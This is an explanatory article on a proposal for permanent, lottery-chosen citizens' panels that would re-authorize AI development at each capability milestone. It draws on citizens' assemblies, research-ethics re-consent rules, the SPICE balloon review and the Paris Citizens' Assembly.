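# Standing citizens' bodies chosen by lot to re-approve AI development at each capability milestone

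## What a standing citizens' body for AI authorization would be

A standing citizens' body for AI authorization would be a permanent public institution whose members are chosen by lottery, serve for a limited time, and vote on whether AI development may continue. It would vote each time AI systems reached a capability level that lawmakers had defined in advance, and developers could not go on to the next level without its approval. No country has such a body. The idea combines citizens' assemblies, which public authorities have convened hundreds of times to advise on policy, with the capability thresholds at which AI companies tighten their own safety rules. The body's repeated votes would replace a single act of public consent, such as one referendum covering all later development.

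### How an ordinary citizens' assembly runs

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Choosing by lot is called sortition, and courts in common-law countries use a form of it to fill juries. By 2021 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had recorded almost 600 assemblies and similar processes. A few led to major changes, as in Ireland, which amended its constitution after assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion.

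Ideally, every resident would have the same chance of a seat, and everyone drawn would serve. Most people decline, so organisers hold two lotteries. They first invite people at random, often 10,000 to 30,000 of them according to *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. They then draw the members from those who accept. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses the example of a German assembly on nutrition, whose organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters while giving each resident an equal chance of receiving one. According to Bürgerrat's *How sortition works*, the planners of another German assembly, with 160 places, assumed that 3% of the people they wrote to would accept, so they planned to draw 5,333 addresses. They kept the estimate low because the second draw cannot use every volunteer.

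Some groups accept invitations far more readily than others, so a plain lottery among volunteers would produce a panel (the set of members serving at one time) that is "far from representative" (*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, 2024). The usual remedy is stratified selection, a lottery with quotas. In an example from *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), a panel of 100 must contain exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. In principle, organisers could draw 100 names from the volunteers, check them against the quotas, and redraw all 100 until a draw passes. But a medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, which would make this hopelessly slow by hand, so organisers use software. The drawback of quotas is that someone from a group that rarely volunteers is more likely to get a seat than someone from a group that volunteers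 in large numbers.

DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* allows at least two months to obtain a commitment from the authority and design the process, then about two more for the lottery. An authority that set up a new assembly at every AI milestone would therefore spend around four months before members heard a witness, which is one practical reason to keep a standing panel. Members should meet for at least four full days, and many national assemblies have met for 15 to 25 days. Local assemblies usually have 25 to 40 members, while national ones in Ireland and France have had between 100 and 185. Members receive pay and expenses, and a team at arm's length from the government runs the sessions.

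The sessions follow a fairly settled order, set out in DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*. Members first agree on the values they will use to judge solutions. They read briefing material, hear and question specialists and interested parties, and ask for more speakers where they find a gap. Then they work in small groups with trained facilitators to weigh options and draft recommendations, which the whole assembly reviews and revises. At the end they vote on each recommendation, and only those that reach 75 to 80% support go into the final report. This kind of talk is called deliberation, which the OECD distinguishes from debate, where people try to win, and from bargaining, where they trade concessions.

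After the assembly makes its recommendations, the authority that called it answers each one and gives its reasons. The authority should have promised beforehand to respond or to act, but its response can be a refusal. This step matters most for the AI proposal because an ordinary assembly only advises, while a body whose approval developers needed before they could proceed would hold a power that most citizens' assemblies have never had.

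### Superintelligence and capability milestones

Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than people at thinking in general, not just at particular tasks such as chess or protein folding. Definitions differ on how capable a system must be. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The same institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that they be better than all humans at most cognitive tasks. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". In a law, the difference between "most" and "all" could decide whether a particular system needed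 permission, since AI abilities are uneven and a system might meet the lower standard well before the higher one.

A capability milestone is a level of AI ability, defined in advance, beyond which development may not continue without a new approval. Superintelligence could be the last of several milestones. The closest existing parallels are the thresholds in three leading developers' safety policies, listed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026): Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. When a model crosses one of these thresholds, the company tightens its security and its controls on release.

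Governments have mostly used a rougher measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. Computation is comparatively easy to count, but two models trained with the same amount of it can differ widely in what they can do.

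A milestone for public authorization could use the same tests as the companies' thresholds. A developer that reached one would have to wait for an outside decision, whereas company policies let it continue once it adopts stronger precautions. A panel of lay people could not determine for themselves when an AI system had reached a milestone, so the design also needs a certifier, a technical body that measures AI systems and makes that declaration.

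### The Statement on Superintelligence

A prominent recent demand for public consent came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) reported the following week that several Nobel laureates had signed it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Tens of thousands of people had signed before the end of the year.

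In the one operative sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the systems controllable, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Even if scientists agreed that a method was safe, the prohibition would stand if the public did not want the result. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, does not regard this as a ban in the usual sense, and describes it in Hardin's release as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

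The sentence gives no method for establishing public buy-in. It does not specify which public counts (Americans, the citizens of every country with a large AI developer, or everyone alive), how much support is "strong", or who would measure it. It also does not specify whether buy-in could lapse. The words "not lifted before" set the earliest point when the prohibition may end, but they do not cover what should happen if the public changes its mind a year later, or if the systems turn out to differ from what people had in mind when they agreed.

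This omission is reasonable. The Future of Life Institute presents the text as a short declaration meant to make opposition to a rush visible, and one that tried to settle voting rules would probably have drawn far fewer signatures. Others have begun to work out the details of the prohibition. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would postpone superintelligence until adequate precautions exist, potentially for decades. A standing citizens' body is one possible way to work out the second condition, turning "public buy-in" from a general sentiment into a procedure with a date and a result.

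### One approval or several

Suppose a country votes once on the proposition "build superintelligence safely", and 60% say yes. This is a one-off authorization, a public decision that permits all later stages of development. Suppose development then passes through four stages. AI systems first match skilled professionals at most work done on a computer, then carry out AI research without human direction, then surpass the best human experts in most fields, and finally become superintelligent.

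The people who voted knew none of this firsthand. They judged the fourth stage using only what was known before the first, and the only caution they expressed was the word "safely". Someone else, a ministry or perhaps the developers, later decides what that word means.

Under renewed authorization, a panel would vote before each of the four stages, and each approval would cover only that stage. The panel that met before the second stage could ask who had lost work during the first, what accidents had occurred, and whether the companies had kept their promises. If a country approved two stages and refused the third, it would keep the systems it already had and go no further until a later panel approved it.

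The same example shows two problems that a single vote would avoid. Each of the four votes could cause a delay. And because members rotate, the people who vote before stage three may know little about why their predecessors attached a condition to stage two.

### What sets it apart from more familiar methods

An opinion poll is the cheapest way to find out what the public thinks, and the Future of Life Institute released one with its Statement. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure does not establish that, because people who did not endorse unregulated development may have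 had no settled view, or may have wanted both regulation and a race. Polls on AI are prone to this kind of overinterpretation. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that they give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. Respondents answer on the spot, usually without hearing evidence, and their answers do not automatically lead to any action.

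A referendum can bind a government, and every eligible voter can take part, so it has a stronger claim to speak for the public than any panel of 100. Its weakness is that each voter can spend little time on the question. A referendum can also follow a citizens' assembly. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia proposed a new electoral system, and the province put it to the voters the next year; 57.69% supported it, short of the 60% the government had required. Voters made the final decision there, but in the proposed body the panel itself would give or withhold approval. A small group that had studied the matter for weeks would decide for millions who had not, and it is fair to doubt whether those millions would accept that arrangement.

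The expert regulator has had more support in the United States. Testifying before Congress in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who agree on little else about AI, both called for an agency comparable to the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines. Landemore, Sorota and Tang responded by arguing for sortition in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. Experts are the right people to estimate how likely a system is to escape control, but authorizing it also means deciding how much of that risk a society should accept in return for new medicines or higher incomes. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) counts acceptable risk thresholds among the "hard normative questions" on which answers vary with culture and values. The proposal would keep the experts as certifier and witnesses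 but give the final judgement to citizens chosen by lot.

Governments also hold open consultations, where anyone may submit a view. Seger and colleagues point out that participants generally select themselves, so the outcome has a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. A lottery with quotas addresses this problem fairly well.

A standing body most resembles the ordinary one-off citizens' assembly, but differs in duration and power. A one-off assembly dissolves after delivering its report, so whether a new one meets at the next milestone depends on the politicians then in office. A standing body continues to exist as its members change. Paris and Brussels have already set up permanent assemblies, though on matters very far from AI.

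### Who decides at present

No existing body chosen by lot can stop or permit the development of an AI system. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore writes that a handful of companies and a couple of governments now decide for everyone else. Companies have consulted the public. In 2022, Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to deliberate online about harassment in its virtual-reality platform, and it later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 participants each. Landemore regards these as one-off pilots. She argues more broadly that assemblies have proved workable but lack a mandate on AI.

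DemocracyNext argues for sortition in AI governance but has no active project on it. Others have gone as far as proposals and campaigns. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, for example, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI.

### What a design would have to settle

The designers of a citizens' body would have to decide what triggers a review. The obvious choice is a certifier's measurement, but the developer holds most of the information the certifier needs and has a reason to report it late.

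Whoever sets up the body would have to decide who sits on it and for how long. Long terms let members build up knowledge, but short terms keep them closer to the public they represent and give lobbyists less time to get to know them.

Members with no background in computing would also have to learn enough to judge technical evidence, much of it from the companies whose plans they were reviewing. Each member who left would take some of that understanding with them.

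The 75 to 80% majority that assemblies ask for works well for a list of recommendations, because weak items can be dropped. It is harder to apply to a yes-or-no decision on the next stage of AI, which has to be settled either way. The law would therefore need a default rule for what happens to development while the panel deliberates, or if it never reaches the required majority.

The designers would also have to specify whom the body's decisions bind. A refusal might stop one company, every company in one country, or, if a treaty backed it, developers everywhere. If it stopped only the companies in one country, the same system could appear in another a few months later.

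## Why permission might have to be renewed

The argument for renewed authorization starts from three claims: consent covers only what people could know when they gave it, each stage of AI development reveals risks and benefits that nobody knew about before, and some later steps are irreversible. If all three are true, a public that said yes at the start has not agreed to those later steps, and someone has to ask it again. Each claim needs qualifying, and the qualifications affect how often a panel would have to vote.

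### What an early yes can cover

People often agree to things whose consequences they cannot foresee, so the claim about consent is too strong if taken literally. A patient who joins the first human trial of a drug knowingly accepts unknown effects, and voters who elect a parliament knowingly let it handle crises they cannot predict. Voters in a referendum could likewise authorize a named regulator to approve every later stage of AI, choosing who would decide about stages they had not foreseen.

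Permission arguably becomes doubtful when new information would probably have changed the answer. Someone who voted for AI development because engineers promised they could always switch the systems off has a fair complaint if that promise fails at stage two, but not if the only news is that the systems are available in one more language.

It is also unclear whose consent a panel could give. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and asks whether informed consent could govern it. A patient can refuse a drug without affecting anyone else, but a nuclear meltdown would harm everyone nearby, so requiring individual consent to a nuclear plant would give each of them a veto, however large the benefits to others. The information a rational person would want before consenting may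 also not exist. In an engineering ethics textbook, Martin and Schinzinger had proposed consent by proxy, given by a group representing many people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. A panel drawn by lot with quotas comes close to that description.

Van de Poel doubts that a majority vote in such a group still counts as informed consent, and asks instead for approval by "democratically legitimized bodies". This is one of his 16 conditions, which also include scaling up gradually and being able to stop. Because a majority can impose unfair sacrifices on a few, he also wants people to be able to withdraw from the experiment. Nobody could withdraw from a world with superintelligence. A panel's approval would therefore be a political permission that binds even people who would have refused, and it would lack one of the safeguards van de Poel attaches to such permissions.

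### What a stage teaches

Asking again is worthwhile only if people know more the second time. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy that can move its sectors one by one from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. Society starts with a probability μ that it will, and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at the rate λ. While nothing bad happens, the probability falls:

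dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it will take ten years on average to appear. After ten years without one, the probability falls to about 8%. In the model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up once people are fairly sure that none is coming.

In this model, society learns by waiting, at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms come to light only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each. Adopting it everywhere gives an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period,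 but reveals whether it is harmful. If it is not, society gains 1 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is a gain of 0.5, so society should adopt the technology at once and withdraw it if it proves harmful. If withdrawal were impossible, full adoption would bring an expected loss of 0.4.

Both models concern the spread of a technology, not the development of more capable versions, and both leave the decision to an ideal planner who needs no one's consent. They therefore support proceeding in stages more directly than they support voting. Their disagreement still matters to the design, because if Gans is right about how people discover harms, a panel considering stage three would learn little from a long pause and much more from wide use of the stage-two systems. It would then make sense to let people use what the last panel approved while the next stage is on hold.

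A record without accidents can also be misleading. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the same disaster is possible throughout, so each year without one is evidence about the next. But a more capable AI system may be dangerous in ways its predecessor could not have been, in which case an accident-free stage two is weak evidence about stage three. Whether the developers kept their promises and whether the certifier's forecasts came true are better evidence about the next stage.

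### Irreversible steps

Irreversibility carries much of the weight. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

today's gain > μλη × the value lost in a disaster

where η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. If η is zero, the right-hand side vanishes and any gain today is reason enough to adopt. Their example of a high η is the use of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to roll back even after teachers had found that the models harmed learning.

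A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Many other steps are hard but not impossible to reverse, because firms reorganise around a system and then find it expensive to do without. A fresh vote is most useful just before an irreversible step. If a government could reverse the step within a month, monitoring and a power to stop it would probably work as well and cost less. This argument therefore supports votes at a few points in development rather than at every increase in capability.

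### The rule in medical research

Medical researchers have a similar problem, since a trial can run for years and its risks may become clear only partway through. US rules require researchers, where appropriate, to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. The National Institutes of Health restated the rule in a 2026 tip sheet, *Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects*.

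In *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, distinguishes giving research participants new information from asking them to consent again. US regulations never mention "re-consent", and a participant who learns the new information and keeps coming to appointments may be signalling agreement by doing so. The international CIOMS guidelines are stricter and require researchers to renew each participant's consent if the study changes substantively or if new information could affect participants' willingness to continue.

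SACHRP wants the procedure to suit the new information. Its list of examples, *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Subjects*, includes new risks, smaller benefits than expected and the arrival of an alternative treatment. If a trial is still recruiting and the news is not urgent, a companion table, HHS's *Additional Information Scenarios and Suggested Options*, suggests a conversation and a note in the records for a minor change, a signed information sheet for a significant change, and a full new consent form for a major change. A standing body could similarly receive a written report on small developments and vote on large ones. A serious accident between two milestones might then justify a vote, even if no system had reached a new level of capability.

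The American rule supports a duty to inform better than it supports an automatic halt. A trial continues unless the participant leaves, whereas under renewed authorization development stops unless the panel approves. But the information is useful to the participant because they can leave immediately, without anyone else's agreement. A citizen who learns of a new danger from AI cannot leave in this way, and a collective vote is the nearest substitute.

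People differ on whether they want to be asked again. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, which reviews the evidence on re-consent, cites a study whose participants were "perplexed" by the request because they thought they had already agreed. In other studies, people wanted to be asked about every new use. *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* found that participants valued the request as a way of renewing their cooperation with the researchers, not just as a chance to leave. But 21 of the 24 also stressed that the first consent had to be sound, and participants suggested a menu of choices in place of one broad permission. A referendum could also offer a menu, letting voters approve stage two, refuse stage four and leave stage three for later. Such a menu would answer part of the case for repeated votes much more cheaply, but only for developments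 the drafters had thought of.

### The SPICE balloon

The best-documented attempt at a similar review was of a British experiment that never took place. The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Its engineers wanted to hang a hose from a balloon one kilometre up and spray about 150 litres of water from it, mainly to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) reports a strong consensus that the test was not particularly risky. The test was controversial because it would have been the country's first field test of a geoengineering technology.

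The public research councils paying for SPICE held back the money for the test until the team had passed a "stage gate", a review between one phase of a project and the next. Slides published by the National Academies in the United States list the reviewers: an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists. Stelzer (2020), in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering*, gives their five criteria, which in short were:

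- The test was safe, and the team had identified and managed the main risks.
- It complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
- The team had described future applications and their effects, and had a way to review them as new information arrived.
- It had a way to find out what the public and interested groups thought of those applications.

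The panel met in June 2011. It was satisfied on safety and regulation, and asked for more work on the other three points.

*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes day-and-a-half workshops in three cities with 32 members of the public, few of whom had heard of geoengineering. Almost all were willing to let the SPICE project's balloon test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with the technology it might lead to. Renewed authorization depends on lay people being able to approve one stage without approving the next, as most of these participants did, though they had no power to decide anything.

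In September 2011 the team announced that it would launch within months. Some 50 campaign groups then signed a letter demanding cancellation, and the main funder postponed the test, according to *Governing science and technology responsibly*, an account by the panel chair's own university, Durham. The team called the test off in May 2012. Its lead scientist, Matt Watson, gave three reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. First, no international agreements governed such research. Second, a patent application on the delivery technology predated the project, but the team had learned the details only a year into it. Third, discussing these matters would take a long time, and the results would become less useful as the project neared its end, so postponing the test amounted to cancelling it. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

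The University of Durham credits the review framework with the withdrawal, while Pidgeon and colleagues mainly blame the patent. Stelzer sees the episode as a warning about wide participation and would return to expert assessment while the technology is at such an early stage. The workshops do not support this view, since the lay participants were more willing to allow the test than the campaign groups were. The panel asked for more work rather than refusing permission, but the project had a fixed lifetime and could not wait. The patent is a good example of something that came to light after the first approval and gave people a reason to reconsider it.

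### Small risks that add up

Suppose the certifier tells each of six panels that the next stage carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and each panel accepts it. The chance of completing all six stages without a catastrophe is 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or 88.6%, so together the panels have accepted an 11.4% risk. No single panel approved a risk that high, and perhaps none would have.

A one-off authorization of the same six stages would carry the same cumulative risk, so the votes do not create it. The sixth panel should weigh the 2% risk of its own stage, not the dangers the country has already survived. If the benefits of each stage really justify a 2% risk, the whole sequence is justified too. But panels may accept 2% because it sounds small, or because the previous panel accepted it. Lawmakers could guard against this by setting a limit for the whole sequence at the start. If that limit were 2%, each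 of the six stages could carry a risk of only about 0.34%.

Such a budget works only if the risk estimates behind it are sound. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA lost in 1986. Managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Over six launches, the risk would be 0.006% at the first rate and nearly 6% at the second. Reviewing every launch separately would not have helped if each review had used the managers' number.

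Statisticians call such mistakes correlated. Suppose each panel has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw that persists from stage to stage. If six panels make their mistakes independently, the chance that all six miss it is below 0.1%. If they all rely on the same faulty test, every panel misses what the first one missed, and the chance stays at 30%. AI panels would probably be closer to the second case, because they would depend on one certifier and on evidence from the same few companies, and each would inherit briefing material from the last. Adding a second, independent certifier would do more to reduce these shared mistakes than replacing the members, which does little.

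Correlation can also lower the total risk. If all six dangers had a single cause that was either present or absent from the start, surviving the first stage would be strong evidence that the later stages were safe, and the total risk could be as low as 2%.

### Wrongful refusals and delay

Repeated votes also create more chances to refuse a programme that deserves approval. If a programme deserves approval at all six stages, but each panel has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing it, its chance of passing every stage is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%.

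The figure assumes that one refusal ends the programme. If a new panel could reconsider each refusal once, with the same 10% chance of error, the programme would pass all six stages 94% of the time. With unlimited attempts six months apart, it would always pass eventually, with an average total delay of about four months. These calculations again assume that the panels' errors are independent, but a second panel given the same misleading evidence would probably refuse too.

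Delay has its own drawbacks. It ended the SPICE test, and six months is a long time at the present speed of AI progress. Unlimited attempts would also help a developer whose system ought to be refused. If each panel has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous stage, six attempts give the developer a 47% chance of at least one approval, and a new random selection of members might be enough to turn a narrow no into a yes. A rule that a refused stage can return only with new evidence would let panels correct honest mistakes without rewarding persistence.

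### Money already spent

Suppose an AI system would cost $10 billion to build, bring benefits worth $12 billion, and carry risks that a panel values at $5 billion. A panel asked at the outset should refuse, because the costs and risks total $15 billion. But if the developer spends $9 billion before asking, only $1 billion of the cost is still avoidable, so the panel should approve. The panel is right to ignore the money already spent, so it hasn't committed the sunk-cost fallacy, but the developer has obtained approval by spending early.

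Employees, lenders and shareholders would press for the same answer. Stilgoe quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that people know too little about a young technology to justify controlling it, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". A panel convened late could have full legal power to refuse but never be able to use it realistically.

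The best reply is to hold the review before the large commitments, as the SPICE funders did when they withheld the money for the balloon. For AI, a developer would have to ask permission before buying the computing capacity for the next stage, or at least before starting training. Some pressure would remain, because a company could build data centres for its existing products and later point out that the capacity was already there. An early panel would also have to judge a system that did not yet exist.

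Before training, the panel could approve a plan on stated conditions, such as a limit on what the finished system may do without supervision. A shorter review after training could then check whether the system met those conditions. Refusal at that point would still be expensive for the developer, but it would have known the terms when it invested.

### What developers could plan for

Early review also partly answers companies that say they cannot plan around a changing group of lay people. Some evidence supports their worry. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. Investors facing six votes might likewise put less money into the later stages of AI, or move it to a country that held only one vote. But the implant case involved uncertainty about lawsuits, and a review with published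 rules and a known date might deter companies less. Some supporters of renewed authorization would welcome slower investment anyway.

A later parliament could also repeal a one-off authorization, and might well do so in a hurry after a serious accident. Repeated votes could be easier to plan for if the law fixed the criteria in advance, gave the panel a deadline and limited the grounds for reopening an approval. The SPICE team had written criteria, but its member Hugh Hunt said in the Science Media Centre statement that the team grew tired of waiting for the funder's answer.

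If the criteria for approval were fixed for the whole of AI development, a panel could not respond to new discoveries, which are the reason for asking it again. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the criteria fixed within each stage and let lawmakers revise them between stages. A developer that had begun a stage with permission could finish it, unless evidence emerged of a serious harm that the panel had not considered.

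## Standing assemblies in Paris, Brussels and East Belgium

A panel asked to renew permission for AI development would need to know what earlier panels had allowed, on what conditions, and whether those conditions had been met. The City of Paris, the Brussels region and East Belgium, the small German-speaking part of Belgium, have each set up a citizens' body meant to continue as its members change. All three advise elected politicians or put proposals to them, and none has a veto. Their experience is mainly relevant to how a new panel takes over from an old one, and whether a permanent body survives a change of government.

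### How Paris chooses its members

The Paris city council created its Citizens' Assembly in October 2021. It seats 100 residents, and the City replaces all of them by lottery when each panel finishes. Three panels served between November 2021 and the summer of 2025, the first for 16 months and the other two for about a year each.

For the 2021–23 panel, the City invited 10,000 people from an electoral roll of about 1.35 million and formed the panel from those who were interested, according to *Paris*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for direct democracy. The roll leaves out residents from outside the European Union, who cannot vote in French local elections. From the 2023–24 panel onwards, the City therefore divided the seats into 80 for registered voters, 15 for non-EU residents and five for people aged 16 or 17. Only the seats for non-EU residents were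 a real change, because the City had already held a separate draw for 16- to 18-year-olds in 2021, among holders of its "citizen card", according to its follow-up booklet, *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025). *Paris*, which was written with AI help, describes the teenagers as new too.

The designers of a national body on AI would face the same choice. Foreign residents would live with the results of an approval for as long as anyone else, and teenagers for longer than most. A lottery based on the electoral roll would exclude both groups, possibly unintentionally.

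As is usual, a second lottery among those who accept balances the panel. Paris balances it by sex, age, education and district. Ville de Paris (2023) told the foreign residents it had invited that a bailiff, a court officer who certifies facts, would supervise this draw, and Ville de Paris (2024) promised the same for the next panel. Supervision is an easy precaution against the suspicion that officials picked the members, which would be much stronger if the members could stop a project worth billions.

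### Who chooses the topic

The Assembly's two main ways to address the council are the *vœu*, a formal request that the City do something, and the citizen bill, a draft council resolution that takes effect if the council passes it. Under the council's rules, the Assembly may submit one bill a year, and the deputy mayor responsible for citizen participation must introduce it. Ville de Paris' *Création d’Assemblées citoyennes d’arrondissement* (2025) counts five requests and two bills from three panels.

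The 2021–23 panel chose its own subjects: reading in schools, energy renovation of housing, and a code of conduct for the street. It sent the council one request on each, and the council adopted all three in March 2023.

After that the mayor's team took a larger part in setting the agenda. The 2023–24 panel split into two working groups. The group writing a bill had to choose between policing, homelessness and advertising in public spaces, a list drawn up by the mayor and her deputies. The other group chose its own subject, greening the city. The 2024–25 panel had four subjects to choose from. At its second full meeting, eight days after it started work, it chose new powers for citizens, which members called "the mandate of all mandates".

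A shortlist can help because the executive is more likely to act on a proposal it asked for, and because 100 strangers may need months to agree on a subject unaided. But it also lets politicians exclude awkward questions. For AI, the capability milestones would supply most of the agenda. The split the City made in 2023 suggests how a panel could also take up accidents between milestones, with one group taking the question it was given and another investigating a subject of its own.

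### The homelessness bill

On 10 July 2024 the council passed a bill on homelessness that had begun in the Assembly. The fullest account of how members wrote it is DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law*, an interview with Elian Belon, the Assembly's general secretary. DemocracyNext's founder helped design the Assembly and Belon helped run it, so the interview is more reliable on how the bill was written than on the Assembly's merits.

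About 40 of the 100 members joined the homelessness group, knowing it would take more time than the other group. They began by defining the problem, then spent three or four months learning about it from specialists, documents and visits. They presented an interim summary to officials and the mayor, and adjusted their mandate afterwards. Next they called witnesses of their own choosing. In all, they heard more than 30 people, held 16 half-day workshops and made seven site visits. The City paid members 50 euros per half day.

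By the end, the group had 43 recommendations. Members and city officials then held three drafting sessions to work out what was possible for each one and by when. After discussions that Belon described as long and sometimes tense, they merged some recommendations and dropped others, leaving 20 measures. The full Assembly discussed the text and approved it unanimously, and two members presented it to the council.

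One measure extends the city's support for young people in the child-welfare system from age 18 to 25, because many French people who end up on the streets have come out of that system. Others deal with social workers' working conditions and a reception centre for new arrivals in France. The bill also calls for 3,000 more emergency housing places. This was potentially the bill's largest change, since 3,600 people were sleeping rough at the latest count, but emergency housing is the state's responsibility and the city could only promise to lobby for the places.

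Joint drafting probably explains much of the bill's success. Many assemblies hand over a report and leave officials to turn it into law, which gives the officials a second chance to reject the proposals. In Paris the members were still taking part when objections came up. But they were negotiating with people who knew the subject and the law far better, and the final text does not show which of the dropped recommendations were unworkable and which were merely unwelcome. An AI panel that attached conditions to an approval would need lawyers and engineers to help write them. If those helpers worked for a ministry that wanted the approval, the conditions could be weaker than the members intended.

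The unanimous vote should also be interpreted with some care, because roughly 60 of the people who voted had not attended the workshops and relied on those who had. This is ordinary parliamentary practice and was reasonable for a bill that the council would examine again. If the panel's vote were final, as it would be for AI, every member would need to hear the main evidence in person.

Belon gave much of the credit to the mayor's support. The organisers had also invited the opposition parties to every full meeting, so that they could raise their objections before the council voted.

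### The bill on democracy

The Assembly's other bill came from the 2024–25 panel, which had asked how Parisians could take part in decisions continuously and at every level, from the neighbourhood to the nation. Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025) gives an unusually exact account of the evidence. Its 48 members studied the law and existing arrangements from September to December 2024, examined problems and possible measures until March 2025, and settled their conclusions in April and May.

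They held 44 hearings:

| Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|
| City of Paris officials, from five departments | 16 |
| Associations and members of other participatory bodies | 11 |
| Academics | 7 |
| National officials and officials of other local authorities | 6 |
| Elected politicians of different parties | 4 |

The City's own staff made up more than a third of the witnesses on how much power the City should share. They know best how its procedures work, but it would be more worrying if the developer's staff made up the same share of witnesses in an AI review.

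Most of the bill's 20 measures improve existing arrangements, which the members preferred to inventing new ones. The City would choose the members of its youth council and its council of European residents by lot, and pay them. Residents could suggest questions for the city's local votes, but the executive would still make the final choice and would have to give them a reasoned answer. The panel also attached 16 proposals for the national government to the bill for information, because the council had no power over them.

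The council adopted the bill in July 2025. Its last article makes the spending subject to funding decisions, and the bill leaves the amounts to a supplementary budget for 2026 and the full budget for 2027. A municipal election was due in March 2026, so much of the money depended on the next council.

One of the 20 measures invites each *arrondissement*, or city district, to create its own assembly, though the panel acknowledged that it could not legally force them to. In October 2025 the City put forward a common framework, drawn up with some of the panel's members. A district assembly would be permanent and have at least 22 members, who would serve for 10 to 18 months and receive the same pay as jurors. The district could replace them all at once, or a half or a third at a time. Replacement in stages would be new to Paris, where the members of each city-wide panel had all left together.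 Only 70% of a district assembly's members have to be chosen by lot, so in an assembly of 22, up to six could be volunteers or members of local bodies. That may do no harm when the subject is parks and pavements, but a body that could block AI development would attract volunteers who have strong views or want to please their employers.

### What became of the recommendations

When the council adopted the three requests in 2023, the City promised the members a *droit de suite* (right of follow-up), under which it would report regularly and publicly on what it had done. It met with the 2021–23 panel in April 2024 and July 2025, and for each meeting it published a booklet that marks every recommendation as done, under way or not done.

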